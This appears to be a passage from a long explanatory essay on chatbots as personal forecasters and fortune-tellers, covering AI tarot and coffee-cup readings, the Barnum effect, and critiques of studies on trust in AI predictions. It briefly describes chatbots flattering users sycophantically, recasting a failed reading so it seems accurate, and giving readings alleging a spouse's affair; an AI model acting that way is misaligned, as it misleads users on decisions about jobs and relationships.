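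But part of any such score comes from predicting what most people would say. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personalities from their writing. The predictions often stayed close to the population average, which gives a small error for people near the average even if the model has picked up nothing about them. GPT-4 did best, but only for some traits.

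*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a finding that giving an ordinary chat model a persona did not improve its predictions of individuals on one large set of behavioural tests. People do something similar when they describe a boyfriend to a chatbot and ask how he will react.

Even high accuracy across a group can leave a lot of doubt about one member. Suppose ten of 100 people like Nadia will lose their jobs, and a tool correctly flags 80% of those who will and clears 80% of those who won't. It will flag eight of the ten, but also 18 of the 90 who will keep their jobs. If it flags Nadia, her chance of losing her job is 8 in 26, or 31%. She would probably keep her job, even though the company could truthfully advertise the tool as 80% accurate. A tool that cleared everyone would be 90% accurate but useless to her, because it would give the same answer whatever her risk.

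### What a personal forecast leaves out

Some of the missing information exists, but the chatbot doesn't have it. For example, Nadia's employer may already have next year's budget, and her manager may have decided whom to protect.

The chatbot gets only her side of the story. If she writes that her boss ignores her, she may leave out the meetings she missed or not see them as relevant. Public questions have biased sources too, but a forecaster can usually compare several accounts from people with different interests.

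Chance also matters more the further ahead one looks. A client might go bankrupt, or a colleague might resign and leave a vacancy that saves Nadia's job. *Predictability of Complex Systems* cites such unobserved shocks as one reason for the weak results in the Fragile Families Challenge, where years passed between the data and the outcomes.

A personal prediction can change what it predicts. If Nadia believes she will lose her job, she may stop volunteering for projects, which makes her easier to cut. Or she may work harder and keep the job, making a sound warning look like a mistake. In laboratory experiments, some people have given up guaranteed money because they believed an AI had predicted their choice. A forecast of next month's inflation does not affect most of its readers in a comparable way.

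All of these problems affect a question people might well ask a chatbot, "Will my ex come back?" The table compares it with a question from the spring Metaculus tournament.

| What a forecaster needs to know | Will OpenAI file an initial registration statement (S-1) to launch a share offering before 15 March 2026? | Will my ex come back? |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as "yes" | A specific document reaches the US securities regulator | Perhaps a text message, a night together or a lasting relationship |
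| The deadline | 15 March 2026 | None |
| Who decides whether it happened | Anyone who checks the public record | The person asking, who may move the goalposts |
| The base rate | How often companies at a similar stage file within that time | How often couples with a similar history reunite, if anyone has counted |
| Current evidence | Company statements and news reports | What the ex feels and plans, and whether there is someone new |
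| Effect of the forecast | Probably very small | It may change what the person does next |

Someone who wants to know whether an ex will come back could instead ask, "Will we be living together again by 30 June?", which has a clear answer and a deadline. A forecaster could then look for a study of separated couples and adjust its base rate for who ended the relationship, how long ago, and whether the two had split up before. The ex's own account would probably help more than any of this. Even then, "he will come back in March" would be false precision, which researchers have also found in real conversations with Claude.

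Often the person wants to know whether to get in touch, which is a harder question. Suppose people who write to an ex get back together more often than people who don't. The message may have helped, or people may write mainly when they already have reason to hope. Alexander describes the same difficulty with elections and the economy, where a bad economy can decide the vote and continue afterward.

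The Forecasting Research Institute is testing how well AI answers such causal questions using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and continue playing. A relationship can't be replayed this way, so even after the ex has replied, nobody can observe what would have happened without the message.

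## Chatbots used as fortune-tellers

Many people use chatbots as fortune-tellers. They ask for a reading of a birth chart, a spread of tarot cards or the grounds in a coffee cup, and the chatbot replies with claims about love, money or the year ahead. Tarot and astrology also turn up in an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations. There is no good evidence that these methods can predict anything. In 1985 the physicist Shawn Carlson published a test in which astrologers tried to match a birth chart to the correct one of three personality profiles. They were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. If a chatbot's reading feels accurate, that is probably because of how people interpret it.

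### Coffee cups, birth charts and fake psychics

The best-known case comes from Greece. In April 2025, Protothema's *Woman filed for divorce because… ChatGPT told her* reported that a woman married for 12 years had filed for divorce after ChatGPT interpreted photographs of her and her husband's coffee cups. According to the husband, ChatGPT claimed that his cup showed he desired a woman with the initial E, and that his wife's showed he was cheating on her with someone who wanted to ruin their home. He laughed, but she made him leave and told their two children about the divorce. He refused to divorce by mutual consent, and the papers arrived three days later.

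Almost all of this comes from the husband and his lawyer, who spoke to the Greek television channel ANT1. Neos Kosmos, a Greek-Australian newspaper, drew on the same account, so its report is not independent confirmation. Neither outlet quotes the wife or reproduces ChatGPT's full reply. The husband also said that an astrologer had once convinced her of unfounded claims. His lawyer, who was advising him to seek custody of the children, suggested that she may already have suspected an affair and used ChatGPT to confirm it. Both men had a reason to make her look credulous. The case is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused the divorce filing, though a reading may well have given her a reason to act on an old suspicion.

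The practice is popular in China. Lu reported in *Why Chinese youth embrace AI for fortune-telling* in May 2026 that a hashtag for fortune-telling with DeepSeek had passed 55 million views. Sixth Tone's *Can AI Change the Fate of China's Fortune-Tellers?* describes a typical prompt, in which the user tells the model that it is a master of BaZi, a Chinese form of fortune-telling based on the year, month, day and hour of a person's birth, and then enters those details.

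View counts are a poor measure of belief, because one person can view many posts and some people view them for amusement. The users in the Sixth Tone article varied a lot in how seriously they took AI readings. Li Xiuyuan, a 24-year-old medical student, had more confidence in DeepSeek than in a human diviner, who "may only have read one or two books". But a tarot reader in Shanghai said that few of the clients who told her about their AI readings cared whether the readings were accurate. Her clients had gone on to pay a human, so they may have been less impressed by AI readings than most users.

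Businesses also sell such readings. Lu describes one user who paid 60 yuan (about $9) for an app's full report and another who paid 90 yuan for a phone grip with a chip that brings up the day's fortune. The Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post (2026) profiled Tian Qi, a Chinese astrology platform that the Singapore astrologer Sean Chan built in under two months by giving instructions to AI software. More than 12,000 users registered in its first two months. Subscribers can ask its chatbot where money appears in their chart, or whether to push ahead or wait this year.

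Chan says he trained Tian Qi on more than 9,000 of his written consultations and analyses. He also thinks Tian Qi is less likely to hallucinate than its rivals, because different astrological methods should give a "congruent picture" of the same person. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, especially when they start from the same birth date. The model can learn to write like Chan from his consultations, but it can't learn which of his readings came true unless they also record what later happened to his clients.

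The site warns that the AI can choose the wrong "useful God", the element meant to balance a chart, in unusual cases. "Wrong" presumably means that an expert astrologer would choose differently, which does not show whether the expert can predict anything. KrASIA's *Think AI can't tell your fortune?* reports a startup's related argument that Chinese astrology is structured enough for a computer to model. Fixed rules let a program draw up the same chart every time, but they do not make its predictions accurate.

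The Japanese warnings concern a different problem, which is fraud by self-proclaimed psychics. *AI fortunetelling scammers fleecing victims of up to ¥500,000 for fake exorcisms* (Shimizu, 2026) relays a story from the magazine *Spa!* about psychics who offer free readings on social media. A former fortune-teller using the pseudonym Manemane told the magazine that chatbots write these readings in the style of famous fortune-tellers. Coast to Coast AM's *Japanese Netizens Warned About Nefarious AI Fortune Tellers* (2026) turned this into a claim that online fortune-tellers are "more often than not" AI schemes. Manemane is the only source it names, so this is one insider's allegation and not an official warning. Victims of such a scheme would also think they were dealing with a human psychic, so their losses would not be evidence of over-trust in AI.

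Chinese officials have acted against online fortune-telling, though not against AI in particular. According to Chinascope, the country's internet regulator included services that promote "feudal superstitions" among the targets of a February 2026 campaign.

### Why a reading can feel accurate

In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer described giving 39 students the same personality sketch, taken largely from an astrology book but supposedly based on a test each had taken. On average they rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept vague statements that fit almost anyone as accurate descriptions of oneself.

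A chatbot can use details supplied by the user, which Forer did not have. Suppose Nadia uploads a photograph of her coffee cup and mentions that her boss has barely spoken to her since the team was reorganised. The table breaks down a hypothetical reply from the chatbot.

| Claim in the reading | Why it might impress Nadia |
|---|---|
| "You give more to others than they notice." | Most people feel this way at least some of the time |
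| "Since a recent change, someone with power over you has grown distant." | She typed this herself a minute earlier |
| "An older woman is working against you." | It doesn't, since nobody at work fits |
| "Before summer a door will close, and you will be glad." | A door could be a job, a friendship or a gym membership |

Nadia replies that there is no older woman at work. The chatbot apologises and suggests that the figure may be someone outside work whose caution is holding her back. She thinks at once of her mother, who told her last week not to resign. The one clear mistake in the reading has become its most impressive part, and Nadia made the connection herself. A printed horoscope can't be revised in this way, and a human fortune-teller can revise a reading only while the client is still in the room.

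By June, something in Nadia's life will probably have ended. That event is likely to remind her of the sentence about the door, while she forgets any claims that nothing reminded her of. Even a few hits can make a long reading seem accurate. If a reading makes eight unrelated claims and each has a 30% chance of fitting by luck, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%.

The initial E in the Greek case works in a similar way. Eleni, Eirini and Evangelia are all common Greek names. If one woman in ten has a name that starts with E, a man who knows 20 women has an 88% chance of knowing at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). Faithful husbands also know women with these names, so a match is evidence of an affair only to the extent that it is more likely when there is an affair than when there isn't.

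Zhu Guoping, who practises a Chinese form of divination, told Sixth Tone that about half of the responses he got from AI tools were "accurate". That figure means little without a count of the responses that would have fitted anyone.

The Asia Business Daily's *AI-Powered Fortune-Telling Services Gain Popularity in China* mentions another complaint, that the results lack consistency. A chatbot's replies are partly random, so the same birth date can produce incompatible predictions, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that a birth date determines a person's future.

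### An experiment with invented forecasts

In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would believe forecasts about themselves that were not based on any information about them. They recruited 300 people online and kept the 238 who finished the survey and passed its attention checks. Participants entered their date, hour and place of birth, took a short personality test and played a ten-round investment game, dividing a virtual $10,000 among high-, medium- and low-risk investments.

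Each participant then read three forecasts of their future investing, one supposedly based on astrology, one on personality psychology and one on an AI analysis of their behaviour. The researchers had prepared the forecasts in advance, using ChatGPT to produce variations on texts they had written. A group of 119 participants got positive forecasts, which described them as rational investors who would earn above-average returns. The other 119 got negative forecasts, which described them as impulsive and predicted below-average returns. Within each group, the three forecasts were nearly identical apart from their openings. The astrological one began with the Moon approaching Saturn, and the AI one with "the digital echo of your actions".

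Participants rated every forecast from 1 to 7 on validity (whether it was convincing and accurate), reliability (whether they trusted the source), usefulness and personalization (whether it described them well). In the statistical model's estimates for women with a bachelor's degree, the positive AI forecast scored about 5.1 for validity and the astrological version scored 0.66 points lower. The personality version scored about the same as the AI one. Since the main text was the same, the AI label and opening lines seem to have made the forecast more credible than the astrological label and opening lines did.

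The negative forecasts scored 1.19 points lower for validity, which puts the negative AI forecast at about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale. So the finding that people "generally" found the forecasts convincing applies mainly to positive ones. Lee (2024) examined this difference further in a master's thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, and found that positive forecasts scored higher on all four ratings. Users may therefore find Lu's phone grip more convincing, since its product description promises "positive" suggestions. The Greek reading was bad news, but it was about somebody else's conduct and may have matched what the wife already suspected.

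### Superstition, or a habit of rating things highly?

People who believed the astrological and personality forecasts also tended to believe the AI one. Lee and colleagues averaged the four ratings for each source and ran a regression, which estimates how one measure varies with another while holding others constant. People who rated the astrological forecast one point higher rated the AI forecast 0.31 points higher on average. For the personality forecast, the figure was 0.46.

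People who believed more strongly in the paranormal also tended to rate the AI forecast as more valid. The researchers measured paranormal belief with 15 statements about topics such as psychics, unlucky numbers and life after death. An increase of one standard deviation on that scale was associated with a rise of about 0.4 points in the forecast's perceived validity, compared with about 0.35 points for a similar increase in positive attitudes to AI. The researchers call the overall pattern "rational superstition", meaning that people believe AI predictions more through intuition and mental shortcuts than through critical evaluation.

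But the same pattern could arise if some people simply rate everything highly. Imagine that each of a person's three scores is the sum of a general tendency, which is the same for all three, and random noise. Let T be the variance of that tendency across people and N the variance of the noise. A regression of the AI score on the other two will then give each of them a coefficient of

b = T / (2T + N)

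If T is 5 and N is 3, both coefficients are 5/13, or about 0.385, which is also the average of the two coefficients that Lee and colleagues found. Their regression included many other variables, so the match alone proves nothing, but it shows that coefficients of this size can arise without superstition.

Several features of the design could have led participants to score the three forecasts alike. Anyone who saw herself as a rational investor had reason to agree with all three, because they made the same claim. All eight rating statements were also worded positively, so a person who tends to agree with statements would give high scores throughout. Lee and colleagues do not list forecast type (positive or negative) among the control variables for this regression. If they left it out, the positive group's higher scores for every source would have strengthened the link.

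Belief in personality psychology predicted belief in AI better (0.46) than belief in astrology did (0.31). One might expect the opposite if superstition were the main cause, though the gap may be partly chance. The link with paranormal belief is harder to dismiss, because it comes from a separate questionnaire. But people who tend to agree with statements would score high on that questionnaire too, and it also covers conventional religious beliefs, such as belief in God and in heaven and hell.

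A tendency to rate everything highly can't be the full explanation either. Participants with more positive attitudes to AI gave the AI forecast higher scores, but this link was much weaker for the astrological forecast, so participants were paying some attention to the source. People who tend to agree with statements should also have agreed that they were gullible, yet self-reported gullibility did not predict belief. The gullibility result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question came after the forecasts, when participants may not have wanted to admit to having been fooled. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that measuring everything with similar self-reports may have biased the results.

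A better test would give each person contradictory forecasts from AI and astrology. Someone who believes only the AI forecast is judging the source, while someone who accepts both is probably just agreeable.

The researchers had expected analytical thinkers to find the AI forecasts more credible than the others. They measured thinking style with trick questions and a questionnaire about enjoying hard problems, and found no significant effect. Thinking style may still matter, however. More analytical people rated the AI forecast as slightly more valid, and plausible effects range from about zero to nearly as large as the effect of paranormal belief.

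Nobody seems to have published an independent replication. Lee's thesis contains two studies, but both use the same 238 people. Participants couldn't ask follow-up questions, so the experiment left out the stage at which Nadia's chatbot repaired its mistake. The data also show only what people said about a forecast, not whether they would act on it. The thesis proposes an experiment that would help with this by testing whether AI forecasts change how people invest.

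### Does mystery give AI authority?

In their Fortune essay, Keane and Tewari point out that many traditional oracles rely on chance. With the Ram Shalaka, for example, a person with a question puts a finger on a random square in a 15-by-15 grid, and a fixed counting procedure leads to a verse of Hindu scripture. Nobody can explain how the square is connected to the question. The answer seems disinterested because no human chose the verse, and it seems to come from beyond ordinary knowledge because its source is hidden. Keane and Tewari argue that chatbots, which are opaque even to their designers, gain some of their authority the same way.

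Ask Delphi, a website that used AI to answer moral questions, received three million queries within a few weeks in 2021. Its designers said they had not intended it as a moral authority. The philosopher Carissa Véliz compares AI to an oracle in her book *Prophecy*. In a podcast by McBrien, Véliz and Patja (2026), she discusses her view that AI is the new Oracle of Delphi and technology executives are its prophets.

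There is little evidence that opacity is a cause, though the comparison is suggestive. Many of the three million queries may have come from people who were curious or trying to make the system say something absurd. Some users of AI fortune-telling dislike the mystery. Ma Litao, a student who tried DeepSeek, complained to Sixth Tone that such readings often gave a conclusion without explaining how the AI had reached it. Tian Qi displays a trace of how its AI picked the "useful God". Li Xiuyuan, the medical student, trusted DeepSeek because he thought it drew on more data than any human could, which is an ordinary reason to trust a source. Many respondents in the Searchlight Institute survey wrongly thought that chatbots use a database, but they did not find the process mysterious.

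Trusting an opaque process can be reasonable if people can check its results. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls the philosopher Paul Humphreys's point that physicists used Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate an answer by running a calculation many times with random numbers, even when nobody could follow them in practice.

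Even ancient oracles were sometimes tested. Pesce's *Limits of Truth* retells how Croesus, the king of Lydia, sent messengers to ask seven oracles what he was doing on a particular day. Delphi correctly answered that he was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze pot. In Herodotus's version, Croesus then asked Delphi whether to attack Persia and was told that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own. If the story is true, Croesus tested the oracle on a question about the present and then trusted it on one about the future. The second answer would have fitted either outcome of the war.

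Chatbots are also less impartial than the grid, and so less trustworthy, though they may seem just as impartial. Unlike the square under a person's finger, a chatbot's reply can reflect what she hopes to hear, because it depends on how she describes the problem and a sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with her.

### When a reading helps people think

Fortune-telling can be useful even if it predicts nothing. Someone who feels relieved when a tarot card seems to mean she should leave her job has learned something about what she wants. Queen Mary University of London's *Cyber divination saibo xuanxue* describes online divination, including readings by AI, as a way for young people in Chinese cities to reflect on themselves. Belinda Lai, an astrologer in Hong Kong, told the South China Morning Post that the outlines she gets from AI are always "rubbish", but she doesn't mind because she only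 needs something to start her own thinking.

Other people mainly want company or comfort. Several tarot readers in Religion News Service's *How AI entered the world of tarot* (2025) value the cards because they quickly get people talking about serious subjects. Lam's *Fortune-telling more about therapy than prophecy in Japan* reports that Senrigan, a chain with around 90 branches, looks mainly for an ability to reassure customers when hiring fortune-tellers.

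That skill includes knowing what not to say. A fortune-teller named Chan (not the founder of Tian Qi) told The Young Reporter, a student publication in Hong Kong, about a client who asked about his father, a cancer patient in intensive care. The fortune stick looked bad, but instead of announcing the result, Chan told the man to prepare himself and spent half an hour talking with him about life and death. But a human fortune-teller can also use a frightened client's trust to sell a fake exorcism.

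A chatbot can help Nadia reflect if it leaves the interpretation to her. It could describe what a card traditionally means and ask which part feels true. If it tells her to resign in March, she has much less to interpret. A study of how people ask chatbots for personal judgments calls such replies "oracular responses." She could still learn something by noticing that the answer disappoints her, as people do when they toss a coin and find they were hoping for the other side. But this works only if she regards the answer as arbitrary. If she thinks the chatbot knows something about her future, she may treat her disappointment as a weakness and resign anyway.

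Reflection also can't establish facts about other people. A vague reading might have helped the Greek woman realise that she no longer trusted her husband, and she could then have talked to him about it. But she couldn't learn from the coffee grounds or her own feelings whether he was having an affair.

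## An experiment on people who were told that AI had predicted their choice

The belief that an AI can predict people's choices can change what they choose, even if they never learn what it predicted. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) told participants that an AI had predicted which of two options they would take. More than 40% then gave up a guaranteed dollar, and some explained that they hoped the AI had foreseen this and rewarded it. The two Carnegie Mellon University researchers ran four online studies with 1,305 people in all. No AI made a real prediction in any of them, so the results concern people's beliefs about AI, not its ability to forecast.

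### Two boxes and two ways to reason

In the main task, participants take either Box B alone (one-boxing) or both Box A and Box B (two-boxing). Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if the AI predicted one-boxing and nothing if it predicted two-boxing. Participants know these rules but not the prediction, and nothing they do can change what is already in Box B.

| | AI predicted Box B only | AI predicted both boxes |
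|---|---|---|
| Participant takes Box B only | $3 | $0 |
| Participant takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Suppose Nadia plays. She could reason that Box B is already either full or empty, and that taking both boxes gets her a dollar more in either case. If Box B is full, she gets $4 instead of $3, and if it is empty, she gets $1 instead of nothing.

But she could also reason that a good predictor has probably foreseen her choice, whatever it is. She will then probably get $3 if she takes only Box B and $1 if she takes both. On this reasoning, she should take only Box B.

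The game is a small version of Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. Nozick first discussed it in print in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). In the standard version, the guaranteed sum is $1,000, the possible prize is $1 million, and the predictor is almost never wrong. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), Benford recalls that Newcomb would have taken one box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being.

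Philosophers still disagree about whether Nadia should take one box or both. Under causal decision theory, she should consider only what her choice can cause, so she should take both. Under evidential decision theory, she should also consider what her choice is evidence of, which can favour taking one. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* cites a 2020 survey in which about 31% of philosophers favoured one box and about 40% favoured two.

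On the evidential view, the better choice depends on how accurate the predictor is. Let p be the chance, in Nadia's opinion, that the AI has correctly predicted her choice, whichever choice that turns out to be. If she takes only Box B, she gets $3 whenever the AI was right. If she takes both, she gets the certain dollar, plus $3 whenever the AI was wrong. Her average winnings are therefore

one box: 3p

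two boxes: 1 + 3(1 − p) = 4 − 3p

One-boxing pays more only if 3p is greater than 4 − 3p, so p, the predictor's accuracy, must exceed 2/3. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that any accuracy above 50.05% is enough with the standard sums, because $1,000 is so little compared with $1 million. Here the guaranteed sum is a third of the prize, so the predictor has to be much more accurate.

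### How many people gave up the dollar

In Study 1, 100 people saw a picture of a robot whose eyes followed their mouse cursor, and read that an AI system would predict their choice. Another 100 saw a picker wheel that would determine at random whether Box B was full or empty. In the AI group, 41% took only Box B, compared with 26% in the wheel group (p = 0.025).

Study 2 repeated the comparison with 601 people and found a larger difference. Some participants first chatted with an AI or made ten practice draws from a random generator, while the others chose between the boxes right away. The one-boxing rate was 15.3% in both random groups, 42.0% among those who had chatted with the AI and 45.0% among those who had only read about it.

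Naito and Shirado pooled the two studies and found that the AI label multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The odds are the number of people who took one box divided by the number who didn't. The share of people who took one box rose by less, from about 18% to about 43%, a factor of 2.4.

They also report that one-boxing reduced earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%. Each person who took only Box B earned a dollar less than they would have by taking both boxes. Since 42.9% of the people in the AI groups did this, the average loss was about 43 cents. That is 10.7% of the $4 that both boxes would have paid if the AI had always predicted one-boxing, and 42.9% of the $1 they would have paid if it had always predicted two-boxing. The two figures are therefore theoretical limits. In Study 1 the software always predicted one-boxing, so the actual loss there was near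 the lower limit.

This calculation attributes the losses of everyone who took one box to the AI, including people who would have done so anyway. About 18% left the dollar behind even when a random device had filled the box, which no theory of prediction can justify. Subtracting them leaves a loss of about 25 cents per person that the AI label might explain, or 6% to 25% of earnings. For the same reason, the paper's estimate that over 40% of participants treated AI as a "predictive authority" is probably too high.

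### What participants believed about the AI

After choosing, but before seeing what was in Box B, participants in Study 2 estimated how often the system would match their choice if they played 100 times. The average estimate was about 62% for the AI and 50% for the random generator. Naito and Shirado had told them nothing about how accurate the AI was.

The average belief of 62% is below the break-even point of 2/3. Someone who held exactly that belief would expect $1.86 from one box and $2.14 from two, so she should take both even on the evidential view. This comparison is arithmetic on the published averages, not one of Naito and Shirado's findings, and individual beliefs may have differed widely from the average. If half of the participants had said 50% and the other half 74%, the average would also be 62%, but the second half would have had a reason to take one box.

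But in that case one-boxers should have rated the AI as clearly more accurate than two-boxers did. The two groups gave similar ratings, and the difference was not statistically significant with the chat (p = 0.634) or without it (p = 0.080), though the second result is close enough to significance that a real difference remains possible. Participants also rated the AI after choosing, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice.

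A belief in 62% accuracy is also ambiguous. The break-even calculation works only if the AI is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both, and a participant who said 62% may not have thought about this. For example, an AI that always predicted "both boxes" would have been right about the 56% of people in the AI groups who took both, but anyone who took one box would have found it empty.

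In Naito and Shirado's explanation, a person takes one box only if she believes in the prediction and also treats her final choice as a sign of what the AI foresaw. Without the second belief, she may think that the AI foresaw what she was inclined to do and still conclude that she can take the extra dollar at the last moment without changing anything. They call the link between the choice people expect to make and the one they make "internal coherence", and suggest that AI strengthens it.

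The evidence for that second step is weak. The researchers fitted several mathematical models to the choices in Study 2. On a measure of fit where lower is better, a model with only causal reasoning scored 729, one with only evidential reasoning scored 716, and a mixture of the two scored 713. In the mixture, evidential reasoning had more weight in the AI groups than in the random groups (0.68 against 0.44), but there is about a 17% chance that the true difference is zero or reversed. A rough calculation suggests that a model with no theory of reasoning, which simply used one rate of one-boxing for the AI groups and another for the random groups, would score about 670. The mixture model therefore seems to miss much of the difference between the AI and random groups.

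Participants gave varied reasons in their comments. One used evidential reasoning almost exactly as philosophers describe it, writing that the prediction "completely changed my strategy". This person would normally have taken both boxes for safety, but assumed the AI was highly accurate and decided that only committing fully to Box B would pay.

Others tried to outwit the AI. They expected it to predict that they would play it safe and take both boxes, so they took only Box B. But if the AI had predicted both boxes, Box B was empty and they would get nothing. Naito and Shirado print six comments from one-boxers as representative, and three of them describe this plan. These people believed the AI could read their character, so their choices are still evidence of belief in its powers. But they took one box because they had misunderstood the payoffs, even though everyone had to pass a comprehension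 check before playing.

### Is one-boxing a mistake?

Naito and Shirado do not treat one-boxing as irrational in itself, since evidential decision theory can justify it. Neal argues against it for any predictor that people could build today. Such a predictor might guess Nadia's choice from the choices of people who resemble her in facts like height, birthplace or whether they have studied philosophy. She can't change those facts or the guess once she is in front of the boxes, so if she takes only one box, she gives up the money for nothing. Neal makes an exception for a predictor that simulates her thoughts in full detail, because she could not then be sure that she wasn't the simulation. Naito and Shirado's instructions did not suggest an AI of that kind.

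Whichever side is right, a person's choice of boxes is a poor measure of over-trust, because two people with the same opinion of the AI can choose differently if they accept different theories of choice. Their beliefs about the AI's accuracy are more relevant, but participants had no evidence of how accurate it was. They took the researchers' word that a prediction existed and guessed that it would be better than chance.

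That guess was unsupported, but it wasn't absurd. In an earlier experiment, described in *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) told 40 people that a program from MIT had analysed their answers to previous questions and predicted their choice. The program didn't exist, but according to Neal, the researchers later found that a simple rule based on those answers would have been right about 70% of the time. Neal adds that this is probably an overestimate because they chose the rule using the same 40 people.

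In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, thirty years before ChatGPT appeared, 65% of participants took one box. Unlike Naito and Shirado, they had given participants false figures showing that the program was very accurate. They called the result quasi-magical thinking, meaning that people act as if their choice could influence something already settled, without believing that it can.

Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal disagrees, and Naito and Shirado's results support him. Their participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 60%, and the prize was far smaller relative to the guaranteed sum than in Nozick's version, yet more than 40% took one box.

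How many people take one box also depends heavily on how researchers present the problem. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two versions of an imaginary game show in which contestants could refuse $1,000 in the hope that a machine had predicted their refusal and paid them $1 million. In the first version, 84.8% of 99 people refused the $1,000, compared with 33.7% of 92 people in the second. The second version added a sentence explaining that the machine collected its information before the show, and comprehension questions about what would happen if the machine was wrong. The two groups also came from different recruitment websites.

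This matters less for the comparison between AI and chance, because both of Naito and Shirado's groups faced the same payoffs in much the same format. It matters a great deal for the 40% figure, because the share of people who defer to an AI prediction could be different in another setting.

The low stakes are another reason for caution. Neal suggests that people in the 1992 experiment may not have thought very hard because only about a dollar was at stake. The same could be true here, where Nadia might give up a dollar just to see what happens. Participants who were more willing to take risks were also more likely to take only Box B (p = 0.003). This suggests that some saw Box B as a gamble and Box A as the safe option, although taking both boxes can never pay less than taking one.

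People who scored higher on a questionnaire about their awareness, use and evaluation of AI were more likely to take one box (p = 0.011). Naito and Shirado conclude that ignorance of AI does not explain the effect. But people rated themselves on this questionnaire, so it may partly measure confidence. The researchers also tested many characteristics in an exploratory analysis, which increases the chance that one would reach p = 0.011 by luck. Belief in free will or determinism was not linked to the choice, so people who took one box do not seem to have been fatalists.

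### Human experts had a larger effect

Studies 1 and 2 compared an AI that predicts with a device that doesn't, so their results don't show whether people were responding to AI or to prediction in general. The 303 participants in Study 3 were asked to imagine three situations: one with no prediction, one with a prediction by AI, and one with a prediction by human experts or managers.

In one situation, the participant has already had an interview at Company XYZ, which makes offers only to candidates it predicts will not interview elsewhere. The company has made its decision and nothing can change it. A second company, just as attractive, now offers an interview. Declining this interview is equivalent to taking one box, because the participant gives up a real opportunity in order to match a prediction that has already been made. The other two situations involved a free data coupon for a phone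 and a low-paid task on a freelancing website.

Participants chose one box in 10.6% of cases with no prediction, 26.7% with an AI prediction and 36.6% with a human one. The difference between human and AI predictions was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.032). So if participants had faith in AI, they had at least as much in an experienced personnel manager.

Part of the gap may reflect dislike of AI more than doubt about its accuracy. One participant did not want to work for a company that let AI guess whether candidates would interview elsewhere. Someone with that objection would go to the second interview no matter how accurate the AI was.

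The comments also suggest that some people did not accept that the decision was final. One declined the second interview so as not to "jeopardize" the offer from XYZ, and another expected the AI to screen out anyone who tried to apply for both tasks. Neither could happen under the rules of the story. But real employers sometimes change their minds, so it is prudent for a candidate to keep quiet until the contract arrives. Participants also lost nothing by declining, since the situations were imaginary.

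### A prediction that seemed to improve

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that comes true because people believe it. The sociologist Robert Merton, who popularised the term in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because customers hear a rumour that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. Naito and Shirado think that AI predictions can work similarly, and tested this in Study 4.

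In that study, 201 people played the boxes game five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. For about half of them the AI predicted one-boxing every time, and for the rest it predicted two-boxing every time. Although these predictions were fixed, their overall accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last because people changed their behaviour. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might conclude that the AI was learning.

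All of the improvement came from the group for whom the AI always predicted two-boxing. One-boxing fell from about half to 30.6% in this group and stayed roughly level in the other. Learning from experience could explain the drop without any faith in AI. Box B was always empty for this group, so people who took it alone got nothing, and many of them learned to take the dollar too.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a group whose Box B was always empty for some reason other than a prediction. They did not include a random device, partly because one that always gave the same result would have deceived participants. So the study shows that a fixed prediction can become more accurate when people respond to its consequences, but it doesn't show that they were conforming to the AI's prediction itself.

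Naito and Shirado also stress that, even after repeated failures by the AI, the 30.6% who took one box was still twice the 15.3% who did so with a random generator in Study 2. But the AI failed in this group only when a person took one box, and anyone who took both boxes saw it succeed. The published averages do not show how many of the people who took one box at the end had also done so in every earlier round, and so had seen only failures.

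Participants' beliefs responded to experience. The paper describes average belief in the AI's accuracy as stable at 57.6%, but its regression shows that belief rose by about one percentage point per round in the group where the AI was becoming more accurate, and fell by a little over one point per round in the group where it was right only about half of the time. Both changes are small, but they are in the direction needed for trust to match the AI's accuracy.

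### Hidden predictions and chatbot replies

The boxes game is more like an employer's secret screening system than a conversation with a chatbot. The AI never told participants what it had predicted, and they cared about the prediction only because money depended on it. If a chatbot tells Nadia that she will resign by June, nobody has set a reward based on that forecast, and she can stay in her job just to prove it wrong. The forecast could still influence her, but only because she heard it, and Studies 1 to 3 did not test the effect of hearing a prediction.

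She may also ask about events she doesn't control, such as whether her company will cut her job. Someone could easily believe that an AI can guess whether she will leave a dollar on the table but doubt that it can predict anything about next year's budget.

The chat in Study 2 is the part of the research closest to ordinary chatbot use. Participants exchanged eight messages with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which Naito and Shirado had instructed to make people feel "Understood" and "Predicted". It asked participants about their last expensive purchase, whether they believed in luck or hard work, and whether they would risk that purchase on a coin toss. Then it summed up their personality and told them it knew what they would do next.

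Chatting with the AI made no measurable difference. People who had chatted with it took one box about as often as those who had only read about it, and they rated its accuracy almost the same (62.9% against 62.1%). Participants seem to have already believed that AI could predict them, and a few minutes of conversation did not strengthen that belief. Months of conversation about a marriage or a career might. Researchers could test this by recruiting people who already confide in a chatbot and telling some of them that their own chatbot, rather than an unfamiliar AI, had filled the boxes.

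## A study of how people ask chatbots for personal judgments

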